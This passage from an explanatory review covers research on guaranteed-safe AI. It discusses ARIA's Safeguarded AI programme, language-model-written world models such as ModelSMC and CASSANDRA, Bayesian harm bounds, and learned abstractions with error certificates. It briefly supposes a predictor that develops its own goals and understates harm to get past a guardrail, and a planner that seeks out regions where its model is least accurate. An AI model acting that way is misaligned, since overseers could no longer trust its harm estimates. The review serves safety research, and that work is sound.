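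When two systems are joined, Wang's construction assumes their random events are independent given what passes through the interface. Two cooling systems on one power supply would violate this assumption unless the interface included the supply, so an auditor would have to look for such hidden connections. Wang also shows that the joint probabilities for a combined system can be inconsistent from one time to the next. Wang describes using such methods for safer AI as still hypothetical. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) continues work on the subject.

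When models with Knightian uncertainty are joined, the combined model may not record which unknowns they share. In *Compositional Imprecise Probability* (2024), Jack Liell-Cock and Sam Staton name each unknown choice so that a model can record when two parts depend on the same one. For example, suppose nobody can put a probability on whether tomorrow will be hot or freezing. Heat would disable the chiller with probability 0.05, and frost would burst a pipe with probability 0.05. If each part treats the weather as a separate, unnamed choice, the combined model allows heat at the chiller and frost at the pipe at the same time, and the upper bound on the risk of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If both parts refer to one named choice, the bound is 5%. An auditor can also see from the name what the two parts share.

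Capucci and Myers extend assume-guarantee reasoning from yes-or-no safety to stability. Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which is zero when a system is at rest and positive everywhere else, rather like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. For a system with state *x* and input *a*, their version requires

(rate of change of φ) + κ(φ(*x*)) ≤ α(*a*)

where φ is the Lyapunov function and both α and κ are zero at rest and positive elsewhere. If the disturbance *a* is small, φ must fall whenever it is large, so the system drifts only a limited distance and returns to rest once the disturbance ends. For the server room, such a certificate could relate the size of a heatwave to the size of the temperature rise, instead of only ruling out temperatures above 40°C.

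Capucci and Myers supply the algebra for combining such functions for parts into one for the whole. Joining parts reduces the stability margin, however, and these losses add up, so engineers must check that enough remains. The two leave practical implementation of the algebra to future work.

### CatColab

The Topos Institute, a research organisation devoted to this kind of mathematics, released an early version of CatColab in 2024. People can already use it to build models together in a web browser, with notations such as causal loop diagrams, which show how quantities raise or lower one another. Each notation has formal rules, so the software can analyse a diagram as well as display it.

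This helps people find and dispute assumptions, since an epidemiologist can point to an arrow and say it should not be there. But CatColab is a tool for conceptual modelling. A well-formed diagram can still be false, and CatColab does not by itself prove that an AI system is safe.

### How the programme changed course

In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped that success would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. In its original call for machine-learning work, ARIA offered £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop AI that could use the programme's modelling tools.

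ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded expectations, so many of the abilities it was meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. Dalrymple already thought it likely that no team would be selected when a colleague suggested stopping immediately. ARIA redirected the £18 million to a wider effort on tools, which now also cover software and hardware verification.

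The second thesis appeared in May 2026, by which time Ammann had become programme director. It describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely and focuses instead on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American military programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack, even on a crewed helicopter. Ammann hopes AI can make such proofs easy enough to produce for much larger systems.

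Software is a sensible place to start because people wrote its rules and can state them exactly. For the same reason, success with software would be weaker evidence that anyone can model traffic or disease. Even a world model of software can leave out relevant details of the machine it runs on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

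Modelling scientific subjects such as epidemics, climate and the economy is a later goal. Ammann suggests the aim there may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Nobody can prove that an epidemic model is correct, but software might show that two of its parts assume different populations. Such checks would improve scientific models, but a consistent model can still be wrong, so consistency alone cannot support a safety guarantee.

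The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its 22 theory projects were meant to lead to a single definition of the modelling languages, about as long as a dissertation. In September 2026, ARIA still described this definition as an "intended output", although several of the projects had closed, including one on the core representation. The platform is meant to let many AI agents edit a model at once, to keep a history of every change, and to accept certain changes only with a proof. Ammann's thesis presents these features and the auditing tools as goals.

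The published theory does not show that auditors can use the results. Researchers could test this by planting false assumptions in a model, giving it to domain experts and counting how many of the assumptions they find. Capucci and Myers, Wang, and Rosas and colleagues prove theorems about models, but none of them runs such a test.

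## Models written or learned by AI

People already build good models of many systems by hand. Aerospace engineers design autopilots around equations for lift, drag and thrust. Epidemiologists divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and write down how quickly people move between the groups. For self-driving cars, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. A few lines of Scenic can describe a car in a random lane with a pedestrian 10 to 20 metres ahead, and software can generate as many such scenes as a tester wants.

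Experts choose every line of such models, which makes them readable but slow to build. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as labour-intensive and hard to scale because it takes expertise and many rounds of manual correction. A Scenic program also covers only the situations its author thought of. ARIA planned to fund AI that could share this work, but cancelled that track.

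### Programs that data can update

A language model can serve as a world model by predicting each next state itself, or it can write a program that predicts it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes such a program as the author of the world model. A program is better suited to a safety guarantee because people can read it and a verifier can analyse it.

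Here is an invented probabilistic program for the server room's cooling system:

```
rate = one of 0.001, 0.003 or 0.01, each equally likely
for each hour:
    the cooling fails with probability rate
```

Suppose engineers record 500 hours without a failure. If the failure rate is 0.001 per hour, the probability of that record is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.61. It is 0.22 if the rate is 0.003, and 0.007 if the rate is 0.01. These numbers are the likelihoods of the three rates. Because the rates started out equally likely, dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives updated probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.8%.

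The data can only shift probability among the three rates in the program. If the true rate is 0.02, more records will shift probability towards 0.01, the nearest of the three, and the engineers will get no warning that all three are wrong.

Finding the structure of a program is harder than finding one number in it. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, was an early system in which a language model wrote the whole program. The system acts in an environment and stores what it observes. If the program contradicts a stored observation, or the planner can't find a way to reach the goal, the language model revises the code. WorldCoder assumes an environment without randomness, where a single contradiction refutes a program.

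### ModelSMC

In a random environment, one observation rarely refutes anything, so Wahl and colleagues compare programs by likelihood. Their algorithm, ModelSMC, appeared in February 2026. It keeps a population of candidate simulators and repeats three steps:

1. **Resample.** If a few candidates hold most of the weight, ModelSMC copies the better ones and drops the worse ones.
2. **Rewrite.** Some candidates stay as they are. For the rest, a language model writes a new version, using the code of earlier versions, feedback on how they performed and a description of the task.
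3. **Weight.** ModelSMC runs each new simulator with many parameter values and estimates how probable the real data would be, averaged over those values. This likelihood becomes the candidate's weight.

A pharmacology test of ModelSMC used a published model of how the kidneys regulate potassium, with the formula for the hormone aldosterone replaced by a constant. The data were potassium and aldosterone readings at five times for each of four diets, or 40 numbers in all. In every run, ModelSMC gave high weight to formulas much like the one removed. That is impressive for so little data, but the original formula was itself an empirical fit. It also dates from 2022, so it may have been in the language model's training data.

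The neuroscience test used the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes how currents through a nerve cell's membrane produce its electrical signals. ModelSMC started from a version with eight parameters and searched for missing currents that would help explain 10 recordings of real neurons. Ten runs produced 1,445 candidate models, and those with an added slow potassium current ranked first in nine of the runs.

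Wahl and colleagues also tried having the language model repeatedly rewrite a single candidate instead of keeping a population. The best models from this version fitted better on the neuron and kidney tasks and on a synthetic epidemic. Their median negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 243.3 for the neurons, against 256.0 with a population, and 36.5 for the kidneys, against 42.9. Keeping a population, however, lets an auditor see which other mechanisms the data allow.

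The weights provably approach the correct probabilities as the population grows, provided the likelihoods are exact and the language model could propose every possible model. In practice, the algorithm estimates the likelihoods and depends on which models the language model proposes.

### Why a good fit is not soundness

A sound model allows everything the real system can do, but likelihood measures only how well a model predicts what the system has done. Two programs for the server room might differ only in whether the pumps need electricity. If the records contain no power cut, both programs have the same likelihood, even though one is dangerously wrong.

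Likelihood can even favor a less cautious model. Suppose 100 independent readings of a room's temperature all fall between 20°C and 25°C. One model spreads its probability evenly over that range, and another spreads it evenly from 15°C to 50°C. The narrow model gives each reading seven times the probability density, so its likelihood after 100 readings is 7¹⁰⁰ times higher. But it assigns zero probability to the room reaching 43°C, which the wider model allows.

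*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write programs for text-based tasks such as household chores and word games. A related problem arises here because many programs can reproduce the same logs, including one that has only memorised them. The system therefore accepts a repair to a program only if it improves predictions on separate validation logs. This exposes memorisation, but it can't reveal a hazard missing from all the logs. Bai and colleagues also found that storing recurring pieces of text made the predicted observations more faithful but the agent's decisions worse.

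### CASSANDRA

*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, January 2026) shows how much an average error can hide. The system models a business in two parts. A language model writes code for whatever follows fixed rules, such as paying salaries, and the system keeps a correction only if it also improves predictions on validation data. For whatever varies at random, the language model proposes a graph of causes, which might include an arrow from customer satisfaction to the number of customers. A search then adjusts the graph to fit the recorded data, while the language model rates how plausible each version is. Neural networks supply the probabilities.

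The same planner ran a simulated coffee shop for 50 days with each of several models. Every model used the true rules for the deterministic part of the simulation, so any differences came from the random part. With CASSANDRA's graph, the planner finished with an average budget of 9,951. It finished with 4,853 when the model treated the random variables as independent, and with 988 when the model linked them in an arbitrary chain. The models' prediction errors were statistically indistinguishable. The independent model left out the tendency of satisfied customers to bring in more customers, which matters a great deal for choosing actions even though it has little effect on next-day predictions.

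In a more complex theme-park simulator, the planner avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in 95% of runs with CASSANDRA, 47% with the chain and 29% with independent variables. The figure was 27% with WALL-E, a baseline in which a language model predicts each next state. CASSANDRA also predicted whether an action was allowed with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for an adapted version of WorldCoder. That version failed to infer an undocumented formula for the rides' excitement and stalled after explaining 86.7% of its training data.

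The coffee-shop graph contains a false arrow between the stocks of coffee and milk. A shop owner could spot that mistake at a glance, but finding a similar mistake in a neural network's weights would be very hard. Both "real" environments in these tests were simulators, so the results don't show how closely such a model would match an actual shop.

### What "verified" can mean

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec et al., September 2026) reported much higher accuracy in simpler settings. A user states the rules of a small world in plain language, along with invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as "stock is never negative". A language model turns the rules into a program. The system accepts the program if it has the right form and satisfies the invariants on a chosen set of test cases, called a probe set. A second language model may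 also criticise the program.

These checks are much weaker than a proof that the program is correct. For example, a program that never changes anything would pass a check that the stock never goes negative. Schwoebel and colleagues state that passing the checks does not show that a program matches the true dynamics. When a weak language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every one, although none was correct in all its branches.

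With a better language model, the programs agreed exactly with hand-written reference programs in all 24 runs of 20 steps across three small worlds. When the same language model predicted each state directly, it got none of the 24 runs right because its errors accumulated. In one of the worlds, the researchers also trained a neural network on 10,000 observed transitions. It answered half of the test cases correctly, and none when the quantities were ten times larger, while the program answered all of them correctly.

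The comparison was uneven because the language model was told the rules and the neural network was not. When the language model received only observations, its program was right in 43% of test cases, and two larger models did no better. Under one rule, a software team gains one new bug for every four units of accumulated "debt", but random actions seldom build up enough debt to reveal this. A simple program that memorised past transitions reproduced all eight test runs in that world, but got only 30% of the test cases right.

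| System | What the researchers checked | Limit on the gap between model and reality |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Agreement with stored observations | None |
| ModelSMC | Likelihood of real data; similarity to a known formula | None |
| CASSANDRA | Predictions on new data; planning in two simulators | None |
| Verified code world models | Invariants on a probe set; agreement with reference programs | None beyond the cases tested |

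All of these checks compare a model with data or with another program. An expert audit would also ask which conditions the model ignores.

### A distribution over theories

Instead of trusting one program, an AI system can keep many theories and weigh them by the evidence. If *T* is a theory and *D* the data, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*T* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*T*) × *P*(*D* | *T*)

The left side, called the posterior, is the probability of the theory given the data. It is proportional to the theory's prior probability times its likelihood. Nobody can list every theory of a real environment, so a learner has to approximate the posterior. It can keep only the most probable theory, keep a weighted sample of theories (as ModelSMC does), or train a neural network to output the posterior probabilities directly.

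Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how such a posterior could block dangerous actions. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote might overrule that member. Always heeding the most alarming member would be safe, but then any far-fetched theory could veto everything. Their compromise is to pick the theory *T̃* with the highest value of

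*P*(*T* | *D*) × *P*(harm | *x*, *T*, *D*)

where *x* is the situation and the proposed action. The harm that *T̃* predicts then serves as the upper limit. For the server room after 500 hours without a failure, the numbers are:

| Hourly failure rate | Posterior | Risk of failure in the next 24 hours | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.726 | 2.4% | 0.0172 |
| 0.003 | 0.266 | 7.0% | 0.0185 |
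| 0.01 | 0.008 | 21.4% | 0.0017 |

The average prediction, weighted by the posterior, is 3.7%, and the highest is 21.4%. The product of posterior probability and prediction is largest for a rate of 0.003, so the cautious limit is the prediction for that rate, 7.0%.

The limit is valid once the true theory has become the most probable one. The product for *T̃* is then at least as high as the true theory's, and its posterior is no higher, so it must predict at least as much harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory becomes and remains the most probable given enough independent observations from a fixed source, but they do not calculate how many are enough. If the true rate were 0.01, 500 hours would be too few, and the real risk would be three times the limit. For observations that depend on one another, their limits hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability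 generally loosens them.

The proof also assumes that the true theory has some prior probability. If the true rate were 0.02, which isn't on the list, the limit would settle at 21% while the real risk was 38%. Engineers no longer need to know which theory is right, but the right one must be among the candidates, and nobody can be sure of that for a city or a human body.

### The disinterested predictor

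LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, wants to train a neural network to estimate posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. A guardrail could then use the network to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. The guardrail would be useless if the network had developed goals of its own and understated harm to achieve them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that the right kind of training makes this improbable.

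In their design, software first rewrites the training text. For example, "This pump is safe" becomes "the manufacturer's 2019 brochure claims that this pump is safe", which is true even if the pump is unsafe. The predictor must also assign a probability to the statement that the pump is safe, because the pump's actual safety could help explain why the brochure and an inspection report agree or conflict. The aim is for the predictor to learn to explain what people write, including any lies and ambitions, without learning to imitate it.

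Training also uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a prediction for its effects, a property the paper calls consequence-invariance. The predictor may forecast that publishing its answer would cause a bank run, but training does not favour an answer for causing or preventing one. After training, ordinary code around the predictor withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

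The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm despite this guardrail:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most 0.1%.

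The theorem takes only a few lines to prove, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, errors often share a cause. For example, a predictor that had learned to treat every reassuring message as harmless could make all 10,000 errors.

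They expect *C* to be small because no signal in training favours harm, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but nobody can yet calculate *C* or *R*. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

Even if both numbers are tiny, harm can still occur, because the theorem measures harm by the posterior rather than by what actually happens. If the data give no hint that a chemical is toxic, a perfect predictor will miss the toxicity and still count as safe. The theorem does not cover uncoordinated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse by people, or interactions between several predictors. It also requires that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk. The paper sets out what the rewriting software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm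 and leaves empirical tests to future work.

### Abstractions with a measured error

Another approach is to let a neural network learn the environment, compress what it has learned into a small symbolic model, and measure how much the compression loses. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes this for agents such as a warehouse robot that must deliver packages without hitting workers or other robots. A verifier checks the small model and issues a certificate stating how well the robot meets its specification in the model and how much the model differs from the warehouse.

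The model's errors add up over time here too. If its probabilities are off by at most ε at each step and the proved collision risk over *n* steps is *p*, the real risk is at most *p* + *n*ε. With *p* = 0.001, ε = 0.00006 and *n* = 100, the real risk is at most 0.7%.

A measured ε is usually an average over the places the robot has visited, so a planner can again seek out places where ε is much higher. For example, the robot might spend 99.9% of its time in a main corridor, where ε is 0.00001, and the rest in a shortcut, where ε is 0.05, which gives an average of about 0.00006. If the robot then always uses the shortcut, 100 steps add up to an error of 5, and the bound is vacuous. Delgrange gives a similar example, in which unseen forklifts use a shortcut that is safe according to the model, and wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified.

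Delgrange cites earlier work that learned compressed models with measurable error and used them to verify an agent's behaviour. Other work gives conditions under which a change to an agent is guaranteed not to worsen its performance. However, current error estimates are conservative and often assume either that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the agent has explored everything. Updating the certificate as the robot learns is still a proposal, as is a loop in which a language model writes a new model after a corridor closes and a verifier sends back counterexamples.

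### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Accuracy | Readability | Guarantee so far | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written programs | Exact in small worlds with stated rules, uncertain elsewhere | High, except for any neural networks inside | None about reality | 2, or 3 after a full expert audit |
| Distribution over theories | Depends on the data and on having the true theory among the candidates | Depends on how people write the theories; a neural predictor explains itself only in part | A valid limit after an unknown amount of data | Aims at 2 |
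| Learned abstraction | Measured where the agent has been | A small model, but its states may have no obvious meaning | An error bound under strong assumptions | 1, with an added certificate |

ModelSMC fits Level 2 best, because it generates many causal models and the researchers compared the results with a published model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model covers everything the laws of physics allow, and measurements at visited places don't provide one for a learned abstraction.

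The approaches could also be combined, with language models writing the theories in a Bayesian collection and experts auditing the few with the most weight. The collection would still need data that separate a harmless theory from a dangerous one. Schwoebel and colleagues tested a way to gather data that tell theories apart, using the world with the hidden rule about bugs. A program that chose its actions to distinguish between the remaining candidate rules found the right one after 11.2 steps on average, while random actions took 14.7 and never settled two of the five cases. Such experiments do no harm in a simulated software team, but they could in a real server room, where the quickest way to learn whether the pumps need electricity is to cut the power.
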